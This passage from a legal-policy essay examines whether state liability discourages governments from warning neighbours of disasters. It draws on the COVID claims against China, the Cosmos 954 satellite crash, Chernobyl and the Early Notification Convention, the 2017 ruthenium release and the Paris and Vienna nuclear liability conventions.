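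In August 2026 the defendants changed strategy. *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026), in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, reports that Hubei province and the academy hired an American law firm and asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment. They argued that the court had no jurisdiction over them and had interfered in foreign affairs. Missouri replied that they were too late. *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the Wuhan court then formally accepted the defamation case, which seeks 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in damages.

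### A duty to notify without damages

The International Health Regulations, a WHO treaty that binds nearly every country, require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international health emergency. The deadline runs from the assessment, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak can delay its notification without missing the deadline. To counter this, the WHO may act on unofficial reports and ask the state to verify them, and the state must send a first reply within 24 hours.

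The regulations do not require a state to pay damages for late notification. Amendments in 2024 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help states carry out the rules, but the committee has no power to punish. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which covers matters such as prevention, supplies and the sharing of pathogens, does not require payment for late warnings either. An injured state could still argue that a late notification breached the regulations and required reparation under the general law of state responsibility. But it would need a court with jurisdiction, which depends on the other state's consent. Albania signed an agreement to let the International Court of Justice decide whether it was responsible, but still did not pay the award for decades.

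### Would damages for silence help?

In the first section's example, with damages of 100, a penalty of 50 for silence and a 60% chance of discovery, silence had an expected cost of 90, compared with 80 for warning. A pandemic does not stay hidden, but others may fail to discover when officials knew about it, because that depends largely on records those officials control. If officials can cut the chance of proof to 30% by sealing those records or never creating them, the expected cost of silence falls to 45. That saves them 45, compared with 30 if there were no penalty, so a larger penalty also gives officials more reason to seal records or avoid creating them.

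Courts can weaken this incentive by drawing conclusions from missing records, much as the International Court of Justice did from Albania's failure to investigate. But they would have to do so consistently, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain for withholding its orders.

The lawsuits offer little evidence on whether any of this happens. Courts did use governments' precautions against them, treating Albania's lookouts and Wuhan's quarantines as proof that the governments knew of the danger. The Missouri judgment led to a countersuit and brought no money. The first weeks of silence in Wuhan came months before Missouri sued, so the suit cannot explain them, although officials might have feared such claims in advance. The American court attributed the concealment to a plan to hoard equipment. It also cited a US government assessment that China was still resisting requests for information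 about the virus's origins, but that resistance could have many causes, including domestic politics. It remains conjecture that governments have learned from these suits to keep fewer records.

Other countries that learn of a danger can warn of it without risking a claim for causing it. Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, argue that the Corfu Channel duty should extend to any state that knows of an approaching disaster, even if it played no part in causing it. They call this an emerging norm and acknowledge that no comprehensive treaty requires it. Such warnings would make it harder for a source state to hide an accident, but making other states pay for failing to share what they knew would give them a reason not to look for dangers.

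## Cosmos 954: strict state liability in practice

On January 24, 1978, Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. Canada claimed compensation under the convention on damage by space objects, one of the few treaties that make states strictly liable. In principle, strict liability should make governments more open, because a state that must pay whether or not it was careless gains little by hiding its carelessness. Yet the Soviet Union took months to answer Canada's questions about the reactor and answered only some of them.

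### How the Liability Convention works

Article II of the UN General Assembly's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), known as the Liability Convention, makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The launching state is the Convention's equivalent of the source state, and the term covers any country that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several countries qualify, the affected state can claim the full sum from any of them. The liability is strict but not quite absolute, because the launching state can reduce what it owes by proving that gross negligence or deliberate conduct on the claimant's side contributed to the damage.

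Article XII sets no ceiling on compensation. The payment must restore the claimant to the condition it would have been in without the damage, in accordance with international law and "the principles of justice and equity". Damage means death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. This definition does not mention the cost of searching for debris, which made up most of Canada's expenses.

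An injured farmer cannot bring a claim under the Convention, so the farmer's government must present one through diplomatic channels within one year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If the affected state does not know about the damage, or whose object caused it, the year starts when it learns these facts or could reasonably have learned them. A launching state therefore cannot avoid a claim simply by staying silent until the deadline passes, but an affected state that fails to investigate may lose its claim.

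If the two states have not settled after a year of negotiations, either can demand a claims commission. Each appoints one member, and they choose the chair together or leave the choice to the UN Secretary-General. A state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chair then decides alone. But the decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a published recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

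The Convention contains no duty to warn. The nearest provision, Article XXI, deals with large-scale danger after an object has come down, and requires states only to "examine the possibility" of helping an affected state that asks.

### What Moscow and Washington knew

Cosmos 954 tracked ships by radar and drew its power from a nuclear reactor. Seven weeks before the crash, the CIA's *Status of Soviet RORSAT* (1977) explained that when earlier satellites of this type finished their missions, the Soviet Union boosted their reactors into an orbit where they would stay for more than 500 years. According to *Cosmos 954*, an episode of the American news program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast the day after the crash, US trackers noticed in early December that the satellite was losing height. Soviet controllers tried to boost it around the end of the month and failed. The Soviet news agency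 Tass later dated the failure to January 6, when the satellite suddenly lost pressure. Counting from that date, Moscow had 18 days to warn Canada before the crash.

In January Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, called in the Soviet ambassador and asked whether radioactive debris might fall on populated areas. The ambassador replied two days later, and on January 17 Brzezinski asked for further reassurance. The next day Washington secretly told its NATO allies. *Cleaning up Cosmos* (Power and Keeling, 2018) says instead that Moscow notified Washington in December that the satellite would probably fall over North America. The 1978 version is more plausible, because a December notice would have come before the date Moscow itself gave for the failure, and even the American trackers who correctly predicted the time of re-entry could not say where it would happen.

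The CIA's *Reaction to the Cosmos 954 Accident* (1978) lists Japan, Australia and New Zealand among the other countries that the United States informed. The United States did not inform Spain or South Korea, and both began to question the value of their ties with it. West German spokesmen initially said they had heard from the Soviet Union as well as the United States, but Canada had heard nothing from the Soviet Union. According to Power and Keeling, the Canadian military's nuclear accident team, made up of part-time volunteers, learned of the satellite only four days before it fell.

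Neither superpower warned the public before the crash. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a former member of the National Security Council staff, defended the secrecy, saying early publicity could have caused panic. Charles Sheldon, an expert on Soviet satellites, replied that people in many countries who followed satellites already had the information from unclassified sources.

### Canada's questions

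The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) reproduces the statement of claim, which describes the exchanges after the crash. On January 24 a Canadian official told the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa that Canada was surprised not to have been warned, and asked for precise information about the satellite and its reactor. The ambassador answered later that day that Moscow had expected the satellite to re-enter on January 24 and had thought that pieces might land near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. He said that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed in the atmosphere and that any pollution would be local and insignificant. He offered to send specialists to help with the cleanup and remove the remains, but Canada said that its urgent need was for answers.

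Canada repeated its questions on January 27 and in three written communications between February and April. A Soviet note of March 21, eight weeks after the crash, confirmed that the reactor ran on enriched uranium and briefly described its design. A second note, on May 31, was more useful to Canada in deciding what to do next, but it came almost six weeks after the first and much more expensive phase of the search had ended.

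Moscow was quicker to admit that the debris was its own. A Soviet delegate did so at a United Nations meeting on February 14, three weeks after the crash.

### The search and the settlement

Canadian and American crews flew over about 75,000 square kilometers in a grid pattern with gamma-ray detectors, and ground teams then checked each reading with handheld instruments. Some of the fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Most of the debris was particles about the size of pepper grains, and workers picked up more than sixty from one backyard in Fort Smith. The operation lasted until October. Power and Keeling report that it recovered only about 0.1% of the radioactive material and never found the reactor core.

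Canadian agencies spent C$13.97 million, and Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 of it. It left out costs such as government staff wages because it read Article XII strictly, according to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989). Canada presented the claim on January 23, 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash. To fit the search within the Convention's definition of damage, it argued that the debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that it had a duty to limit the harm.

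Canada raised the missing warning twice in its statement of claim. It argued that the Soviet Union, by not giving notice of the re-entry or answering questions promptly, had failed to minimize the harm. But Canada did not ask for any money for that failure. It claimed the cost of the cleanup and did not estimate how much a warning would have saved. Canada also argued that the satellite's entry into its airspace had violated its sovereignty, which would have been a separate breach of international law. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, contends that the Convention ruled out this separate claim.

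The two governments settled in April 1981 without a claims commission. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, just under half the claim and about 21% of what Canada had spent. The agreement describes the payment as a "full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. It does not mention liability, the Convention or the missing warning. It also does not call the payment ex gratia (made without admitting a legal duty to pay), but it left Moscow free to describe it that way. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* rejects the view that the low figure shows the Convention is inadequate, citing earlier lump-sum settlements, the length of the negotiations and political considerations.

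### Did strict liability affect what Moscow told Canada?

Silence offered the Soviet Union little protection from a claim, because the country had officially informed the United Nations of the launch, American trackers had followed the satellite down, and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering. In the first section's example, if discovery is certain, staying silent costs 100 and warning costs 80, even with no penalty for silence.

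That model starts after an accident, but Moscow had to decide whether to give a warning before anyone knew where the satellite would fall. Suppose there was a 30% chance of damage, roughly the share of the Earth's surface that is land. Let c again be the loss of standing when the truth comes out, and assume that nobody would have noticed a fall into the ocean. The expected loss from a warning is then c + 24, because the loss of standing is certain, and the expected loss from silence is 30 + 0.3c. Silence has the smaller expected loss once c exceeds about 8.6. Assuming that an ocean fall would go unnoticed overstates the case for silence, because Washington already knew, but the example shows how a government can prefer to wait even when strict liability and certain identification both favor a warning.

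Soviet behavior after the crash also suggests a concern with reputation. According to the CIA's *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978), a Soviet academician suggested in February that the satellite had collided with another object, which the CIA's analyst thought was an attempt to save face. The explanation had little legal value because a launching state owes compensation regardless of why its satellite fell. At most, it could have allowed the Soviet Union to share the compensation with another country, if it had been able to identify that country's satellite as the other object.

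The United States had not launched the satellite and faced no liability claim, yet the Guardian, quoted in the same CIA memo, complained that Washington took almost three weeks to tell other governments. This shows that governments can delay a warning for weeks without any liability at stake. It does not show that liability was irrelevant to the Soviet Union, because American officials had their own reasons for caution, including fear of panic and the talks with Moscow.

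Strict liability also leaves the amount owed open to dispute. Canada had to show that its search costs were reasonable, and the ambassador's assurance that the reactor would burn up completely implied that there was little to search for. Detailed answers about the fuel might have helped Canada justify a larger search or run a cheaper one. The satellite was also military, which alone may explain the slow replies.

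### The 1992 principles on nuclear power in space

After the crash, Sweden's foreign minister pointed out that no rule required a state to inform countries threatened by a falling satellite. The UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992) addressed this gap for satellites that carry nuclear power sources. According to Sholtis and Rashkow, two American officials, the UN's legal subcommittee on outer space approved the principles on notification before it could agree on the full set.

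Principle 5 requires the launching state to inform the countries concerned and the UN Secretary-General as soon as it knows of a malfunction that could bring radioactive material back to Earth, and to update them more often as re-entry approaches. The warning must include the orbit, the general function of the spacecraft, the type of power source, and the fuel and radioactive parts likely to reach the ground. Canada had spent months asking for much of this information. The warning need not include the cause of the malfunction, so a government can comply without admitting a mistake.

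Other principles call for prompt answers to further questions, "as far as reasonably practicable", and for an immediate offer of help with the cleanup. Principle 9 repeats the Convention's rule on liability. It also settles the point that Canada had needed to argue, by including search, recovery and cleanup costs in the compensation, even the cost of help from third countries.

The principles cover both warnings and liability but do not connect them. A launching state owes the same whether or not it warns promptly, except to the extent that its silence makes the damage worse. The principles are a General Assembly resolution, which does not bind states as a treaty does, and they do not cover the ordinary rocket parts that make up most falling debris.

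### Debris on foreign soil since 2024

About a tonne of space debris falls to Earth every week, according to The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026). In 2025 the Government of Canada told the United Nations that no re-entry since Cosmos 954 had caused comparable damage, but suggested reviewing whether states were meeting their treaty obligations as re-entries increased.

Asahi Shimbun's *頭上から落ちてくる巨大な「宇宙ごみ」* (2026) describes a burning piece of metal, wider than a school bus, that hit farmland in the Kenyan village of Mukuku in December 2024. It is not always possible to tell from such an object who owns it, and Kenya could not bring a claim under the Convention without naming a launching state. The Convention also excludes harm to a launching state's own nationals, so when part of a discarded battery pallet from the International Space Station went through the roof of a Florida house in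 2024, any claim for compensation had to be domestic. Brown's *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet* (2026) notes that the space treaties give victims no direct international claim against the companies involved.

The clearest recent dispute between two states is between Mexico and the United States. Debris from Starship, the rocket that the American company SpaceX launches from southern Texas, has washed up on a Mexican beach near the border since May 2025. *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Mexico's foreign ministry holds the United States liable under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. A Mexican official said SpaceX had given his government no direct, formal information. SpaceX says independent tests show the debris is harmless, but it has not published the tests.

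Mexico has been secretive too. It finished a study of the debris in July 2025 but did not release it, and its environmental prosecutor has classified the case files. Local fishermen and conservationists report losses of fish, turtle nests and dolphins, but no published study has measured the damage. Corona's *Lanzamiento de Space X* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Claudia Sheinbaum said coordination with Washington was working and did not rule out legal action. By December 3 Mexico had asked the United States to move the launches, according to Tribuna's *México pide a Estados Unidos acuerdo sobre espacio aéreo, aclara Sheinbaum* (2026). The Convention's one-year period for claiming for any damage from the May 2025 debris has probably expired, but Mexico could still claim for recent flights.

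When a privately launched satellite falls and causes damage, the company knows what fell, but the state owes the compensation. In November 2026, Estonia's cabinet backed a bill that would let the state recover all of that compensation from the satellite's operator, even if the operator was not at fault. Teige (2026) writes in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* that operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident. Because it could recover the compensation, the Estonian government would have less to lose by warning its neighbors. But an operator that might owe more than its insurance covers would have a reason to hide a malfunction from the government.

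## Chernobyl: a late warning and a notification treaty without liability

In April 1986, eight years after Cosmos 954 fell on Canada, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the fallout spread across most of Europe. The Soviet Union again failed to warn other countries, and this time it paid them nothing. Within six months, governments had negotiated and adopted a treaty that requires states to report nuclear accidents but contains no rule on compensation.

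### From the explosion to the announcement

The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, April 26, during a test of how long the plant could keep producing electricity after a power cut. *The Chernobyl Accident* (Malone, 1987) describes how the operators had switched off the emergency cooling and pulled out nearly all the control rods. Two gas explosions blew the roof off. The reactor had no containment structure, so its graphite burned in the open air and released a cloud of radioactive smoke.

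Officials in Moscow heard of the accident within hours, but the first reports were wrong. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents, includes the diary of Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. According to the diary, the plant's director reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The Energy Ministry first reported that the fire had ended at 3:30 a.m. and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat. That morning the leadership formed a commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, who flew to Chernobyl later in the day and found the situation much worse. At 2 p.m. on Sunday, buses began evacuating Pripyat's 45,000 residents.

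At about 9 a.m. Moscow time on Monday, April 28, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, walked past a radiation detector and set off its alarm. The Swedes first suspected a leak at Forsmark, but monitoring stations across the country were also recording unusually high radiation, and the winds suggested a source in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials said they knew of none.

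The Politburo held an emergency session the same day. The working record of the CPSU Politburo (1986) shows that members had conflicting reports of where the radiation was going. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary for energy, said the cloud had spread 60 kilometers. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, said it had reached Vilnius the day before, almost 500 kilometers from Chernobyl in the direction of Sweden. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, said it was moving south and west. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, wanted to issue a statement quickly, and several members agreed. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested giving "our friends" special information because they bought Soviet reactors, but Gorbachev wanted to inform the Soviet public first. In the published record, nobody proposed warning the countries in the cloud's path or mentioned Sweden.

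At 9 p.m. a Soviet television announcer read a short statement reporting that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that people were receiving help, and that the government had set up a commission. It gave no date for the accident and no radiation readings. The broadcast came almost 68 hours after the explosion, 31 hours after the evacuation of Pripyat began, and about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark.

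The next morning Dolgikh called the situation "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed", according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986). By then foreign governments doubted even the accurate parts of what Moscow told them. American intelligence agencies thought the official figure of two deaths "preposterous", although two people had died on the first day.

A detailed account followed four months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Scrap Atomic Energy Plans* reports that Valery Legasov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, spoke in August to 500 experts from more than 50 countries at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear organization in Vienna. The Soviet report to that meeting was unusually frank about the operators' mistakes but much less frank about the reactor.

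Savranskaya (2020) points out in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, the National Security Archive's second volume of documents, that the leaders already knew the design was also at fault. Shcherbina had told them so on July 3, according to the record of that day's session of the CPSU Politburo (1986). He considered the operators' mistakes the key cause but listed serious flaws in the design. When cooling water turned to steam, the reaction sped up, twice as strongly as the designers had projected. The rods meant to stop the reaction could briefly strengthen it as they entered the core. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted the Soviet emphasis on the operators in 1986, then gave more weight to the design in a revised report in 1992.

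### Why Moscow waited

Bad information from the plant explains most of the first day. The diary and the ministry's report agree on what Moscow heard, and Ryzhkov told the Politburo on Monday that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm". The notes in *Политбюро, 28 апреля 1986 года* (Медведев, 1986) describe even Monday's briefing as scant and misleading about the scale of the accident, but the party secretary Vadim Medvedev, who wrote them, evidently made that comment with hindsight.

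Misleading reports cannot explain the delay after Sunday afternoon, because by then the government was evacuating Pripyat. The reports themselves also need explaining. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist who wrote to the party's Central Committee after the accident, said that the radiation in Pripyat was clear within an hour, but that local officials were paralyzed without orders from Moscow. The plant's managers also had reason to fear punishment. The authorities had opened a criminal investigation by Monday, and a Soviet court tried several of the managers in 1987. If fear of blame shaped the director's first report, he feared blame from his own government.

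The evidence for secrecy is also strong, though much of it concerns the following months. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, copied the secret records of the Politburo's Chernobyl group in 1991 and kept one of the originals. Her essay for the National Security Archive quotes a count of 10,198 people under hospital examination and treatment on May 12. On May 8, the group recorded that the Health Ministry was raising the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. In August, officials recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much normal meat and distributing the products across the country. The government hid this information from its own citizens, who could not bring an international claim, so fear of foreign claims is not needed to explain the secrecy.

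It is harder to show that anyone deliberately decided to keep the accident secret from foreigners during the first two days. Such a decision may not have been necessary, because officials released information only on orders from above, and the silence continued until the Politburo decided to end it. The KGB chief, Viktor Chebrikov, said on Monday that the population was calm, but that only a small circle knew about the accident.

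Gromyko's request for a statement that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic" is direct evidence of a fear of panic. However, he was talking about the wording, and the record does not show that he or anyone else wanted to delay the statement. The KGB in Kiev also had informers watching foreign students for signs of panic.

The evidence that Soviet leaders worried about prestige is stronger for July than for April. In July, Shcherbina reported that experts expected an international inspection to leave the reactor "ostracized", and he spoke of regaining the nuclear industry's reputation. On April 28, Gromyko mentioned friendly countries that had bought Soviet reactors, which suggests that the leaders were already thinking about customers, but he was arguing for telling those countries more.

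The evidence for fear of claims is the weakest. The published excerpts from the April 28 session do not mention foreign claims. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, told the meeting that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. In the first section's model, silence costs more than reporting when discovery is certain, even without a penalty. A government worried mainly about compensation should therefore have warned its neighbors as soon as it expected others to find out.

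Claims might have had more influence on what Moscow disclosed later. Shcherbina's July report listed 104 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl in five years, 35 of them caused by staff negligence, and a 1982 accident there that the ministry had investigated poorly. A foreign government trying to prove a lack of due diligence would have wanted this evidence. But the July records show leaders worrying about the industry's reputation and arguing over which ministry was to blame, and those concerns would also explain why they did not publish the findings.

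### Why no government brought a claim

Complaints began within two weeks. Malone collected the press reports, which range from an Italian farmer who sued the Soviet Union for $730 to a resolution of the European Parliament calling on Moscow to compensate Western European farmers. The state of Oregon announced a bill of $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables, a kind of expense that the Trail Smelter tribunal had refused to reimburse. West Germany went furthest and demanded that Moscow pay for its farmers' losses. Sweden studied a claim but thought it unlikely to succeed, and Britain kept open the possibility of making one. None of these governments took the Soviet Union to a court or tribunal.

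One obstacle was that the Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention on civil liability for nuclear accidents, so no treaty applied. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), Julia Schwartz notes that the Soviet Union had no special law on compensation for nuclear damage either, so even Soviet victims depended on the political will of their government.

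Customary law offered more general principles but no clear way to obtain payment. Malone thought the Soviet Union "certainly responsible" under international law, but considered recovery uncertain and enforcement practically impossible. She identified three possible grounds for a claim: strict liability for extremely dangerous activities, failure to take reasonable care, and sending neighboring states more pollution than they could reasonably be expected to endure. She considered strict liability the weakest. The other two would have required a court to decide what was reasonable, and no court could hear the case without Soviet consent.

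A claim over the missing warning would have been simpler in one respect, because the delay was public knowledge. Malone cites the Corfu Channel judgment, in which Albania had to pay after failing to warn ships of a known danger. But Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer who also contributed to the collection by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, found it very difficult to identify any duty that required the Soviet Union to inform its neighbors in good time. A 1979 treaty on air pollution, which the Soviet Union had joined, may not have covered radioactivity. A claimant would also have had to separate the harm caused by the fallout from the extra harm caused by the delay. For example, an earlier warning would not have kept the cloud out of Sweden, but farmers could have used it to keep cows off fresh grass.

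Much of the damage was also hard to attribute to the Soviet Union alone. Governments banned the sale of milk and vegetables, and the European Community stopped imports of fresh food from Eastern Europe, which cost Poland an estimated $1 million in May. Such a loss could be attributed to the fallout or to an excessive ban, depending on what level of contamination was dangerous, and countries had no common standard for this. According to IAEA records, Hungary complained in September that other countries had unjustifiably restricted its exports. International law did not always require compensation for this kind of economic loss, even when the cause was clear.

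Potential claimants also had to consider their liability for their own pollution. Malone reports that Britain hesitated because a claim might set a precedent for Scandinavian countries that wanted compensation for acid rain. Countries with nuclear plants had a similar reason for caution, since a rule that made the Soviet Union pay could one day apply to them. They also knew that a state could pay compensation without reference to legal liability, as the United States had done when it paid Japan $2 million after its 1954 hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. The Soviet Union made no such ex gratia payment after Chernobyl.

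Farmers outside the Soviet Union therefore looked to their own governments for compensation. West Germany had to compensate its farmers under its own law, and Britain paid upland sheep farmers whose lambs were too contaminated to sell. Austrian farmers asked their government for nearly $5.5 million, blaming it for failing to enforce its controls on vegetable sales. In May, Italian farmers estimated their losses at $3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought damage in its country might reach billions, although both figures were early estimates from parties hoping to be paid.

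### The Early Notification Convention

The IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985. After Chernobyl, experts from 62 states turned this earlier work into two treaties in about a month. The IAEA's members adopted both on September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident came into force on October 27, and by November 2005 it had 97 parties.

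The duty to notify depends on three conditions:

- The accident involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list and under the state's jurisdiction or control. The list covers reactors of any kind, fuel and waste facilities, the transport of nuclear material, and radioactive sources used in medicine, industry and spacecraft.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could be "of radiological safety significance for another State".

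If these conditions hold, the state must notify, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that the accident may affect. It must say what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then supply any further information it has on the facility, the cause, the size, composition and likely development of the release, the weather, and the protective measures taken or planned. Affected parties may ask for more information.

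A frank report under the Convention is riskier for the source state than one under the 1992 principles on nuclear power in space, because it includes the cause, whereas the 1992 principles let a government warn others without explaining the malfunction. At Chernobyl, the established cause would have included a reactor whose chain reaction sped up when it lost cooling water. The Convention also lacks use immunity, a rule that what someone reports may not be used as evidence against them in specified proceedings. Berthold Moser, an Austrian lawyer, writes in the collection by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA that countries may use the information without restriction unless the source state provided it in confidence. A cautious government could therefore mark its account of the cause as confidential, although it is unclear how much that would protect it in a later claim.

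Pelzer mainly criticizes the third condition, because the state where the accident happened decides whether a release could matter to anyone else. He describes the Convention's obligations as binding "the willing only". After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union asserted that the release had no harmful effects abroad. Pelzer believes it would probably not have notified its neighbors even if the Convention had been in force, and that the Convention would have allowed this.

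This may give the source state too much freedom, although the treaty covers releases that "could be" significant and states must apply treaties in good faith. A government that knew a radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius would have struggled to use that freedom to defend its silence. But its neighbors would have needed its internal records to show what it knew, and those records stayed secret for years. Pelzer still considers the Convention an improvement because governments no longer have to rely on vague custom, and many have added more precise agreements with their neighbors.

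The duty to notify covers accidents at military reactors but not accidents with nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets each state decide whether to report other accidents, including those involving weapons or weapons tests. Moser calls this a regrettable omission and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their weapons. India objected to the omission when it signed. The Soviet Union promised to report weapons accidents anyway and called on other states to do the same. Its promise appears in the IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime for the Safe Development of Nuclear Energy* (1986), a set of Soviet proposals dated the day before the treaties were adopted.

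The second treaty, on assistance after a nuclear accident, is weaker. A state that receives a request for help must answer promptly but does not have to agree. An earlier draft would have required it to use its best endeavors to help. The treaty also sets out who pays for the help and who deals with claims if the helpers cause damage, so the negotiators discussed liability for the rescue but not for the accident.

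### Was liability left out on purpose?

The delegates knew that the question of liability was open. In their September proposals, the Soviets listed early notification first and liability eighth, and suggested that a separate treaty might cover states' liability for damage abroad. It might also cover liability for "unwarranted" measures taken on the pretext of protecting against fallout, such as unjustified trade restrictions and false information. Under such a treaty, the Soviet Union could have answered a West German claim for spoiled vegetables with its own claim over import bans. The Soviets also wanted common contamination limits, partly to help decide which claims were justified. According to IAEA records of the same conference, another delegation wanted better rules on civil liability but thought that safety standards should come first.

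Work on liability began almost as soon as the notification treaty was in force. At the first *Meeting of OECD/NEA Group of Governmental Experts on Third Party Liability* (1986) after Chernobyl, held in Paris in late November, participants generally agreed that state liability caused difficulties for many Eastern Bloc countries. In December the IAEA's governing board ordered a study of the law on international liability, and in February 1987 it asked the agency's staff to consider whether a new treaty on state liability was necessary. *Modernization of the International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (Šoljan, 1998) reports that a draft resolution in 1988 called for priority work on "international liability", but delegates replaced the phrase with a vaguer reference to liability for nuclear accidents. They feared that a debate about the liability of states would weaken interest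 in making operators pay.

This sequence suggests that governments separated notification from liability so that they could agree quickly on notification, the easier subject. It does not show that they left liability out to make states less afraid of reporting accidents. A treaty designed for that purpose would have barred the use of a warning as evidence, or at least not required states to report the cause of the accident. The Early Notification Convention does neither, and a state that gives notice remains as exposed to a claim as it was before 1986.

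### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. No government had reported an accident. The IAEA asked its members for information, and none acknowledged a release that could explain the readings.

Olivier Masson and colleagues later collected measurements from most of the continent and published them in 2019 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Ruthenium concentrations ranged from less than a millionth of a becquerel per cubic meter of air to more than 0.15 becquerels, too low to endanger health. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Working backward from the spread of the cloud, the team placed the source in the southern Urals and estimated the release at about 250 trillion becquerels. Almost no other radioactive substances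 accompanied the ruthenium, so a reactor accident was very unlikely. The team concluded that the ruthenium had probably escaped at a late stage of reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used fuel, and that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier.

These findings pointed to Mayak, a Russian reprocessing complex in the southern Urals with a long history of military work. Russia's weather service reported in November that ruthenium levels at Argayash, a town near the complex, had reached 986 times those of the previous month. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns Mayak, denied any accident there. Its commission suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA had found no record of a satellite containing ruthenium coming down at that time. An international group of experts convened by a Russian institute in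 2018 ended its work without agreeing on a source.

If the release did come from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the Early Notification Convention. The Convention covers reprocessing plants, and the cloud crossed borders, but Russia could argue that the concentrations were too low to have safety significance for other countries. The French nuclear safety institute estimated that a release of this size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometers of the plant. The people living that close to Mayak were Russians, and the Convention does not require a state to warn its own citizens.

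Fear of foreign claims is an unlikely reason for the denial, because nobody abroad appears to have suffered damage that a court would compensate. The notification treaty imposes no liability, yet nobody admitted the release. Strict liability would probably not have changed that, since compensation for harmless readings would have been close to zero. The treaty has no penalty for failing to report, and it would have needed one to make admitting the release more attractive than staying silent.

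## Nuclear accidents: making the operator pay instead of the state

The 1960 Paris Convention, which Western European governments adopted 26 years before Chernobyl, makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident and imposes no liability on the state that licensed it. The 1963 Vienna Convention, which any country may join, does the same. If fear of claims keeps governments from reporting accidents, these treaties ought to help, because reporting one mostly puts a company's money at risk.

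### How channeling works

Suppose a weld fails in a reactor and the fallout ruins a dairy farm across the border, in a country that belongs to the same convention. Both conventions channel all liability to the operator, so the farmer doesn't have to find out who made the weld and has no claim against the supplier, the builder or the designer. Liability is also strict, so the farmer must prove only that radiation from the plant caused the loss.

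Claims from every country go to a court in the country where the accident happened. That court applies its own law and must treat foreign and local victims alike. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, usually as a condition of its license, so that there is money to pay victims.

In return, the operator gets some protection. A state may cap what its operators owe, but not below the convention's minimum. The original Paris Convention set the operator's liability at between 5 and 15 million special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.40 in 2016. Victims had ten years to claim. The operator owes nothing if an accident results directly from armed conflict or civil war.

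Suttenberg's *Who Pays?* presents strict liability and the single court as a bargain in which victims get compensation quickly but may not get all of it. The bargain also makes candor less risky. A frank account of the cause can decide a case under a fault standard, but under channeling a government can reveal that a valve was defective or a shift supervisor was asleep without increasing what the operator owes. Suppliers, who may understand a design flaw better than anyone, can also speak without risking a claim from victims.

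### Higher limits and wider coverage

At the time of Chernobyl, a victim in a country in the Vienna Convention had no rights under the Paris Convention, and vice versa. The 1988 Joint Protocol linked the two, so victims in a country that has joined the protocol and one convention can benefit from the other convention.

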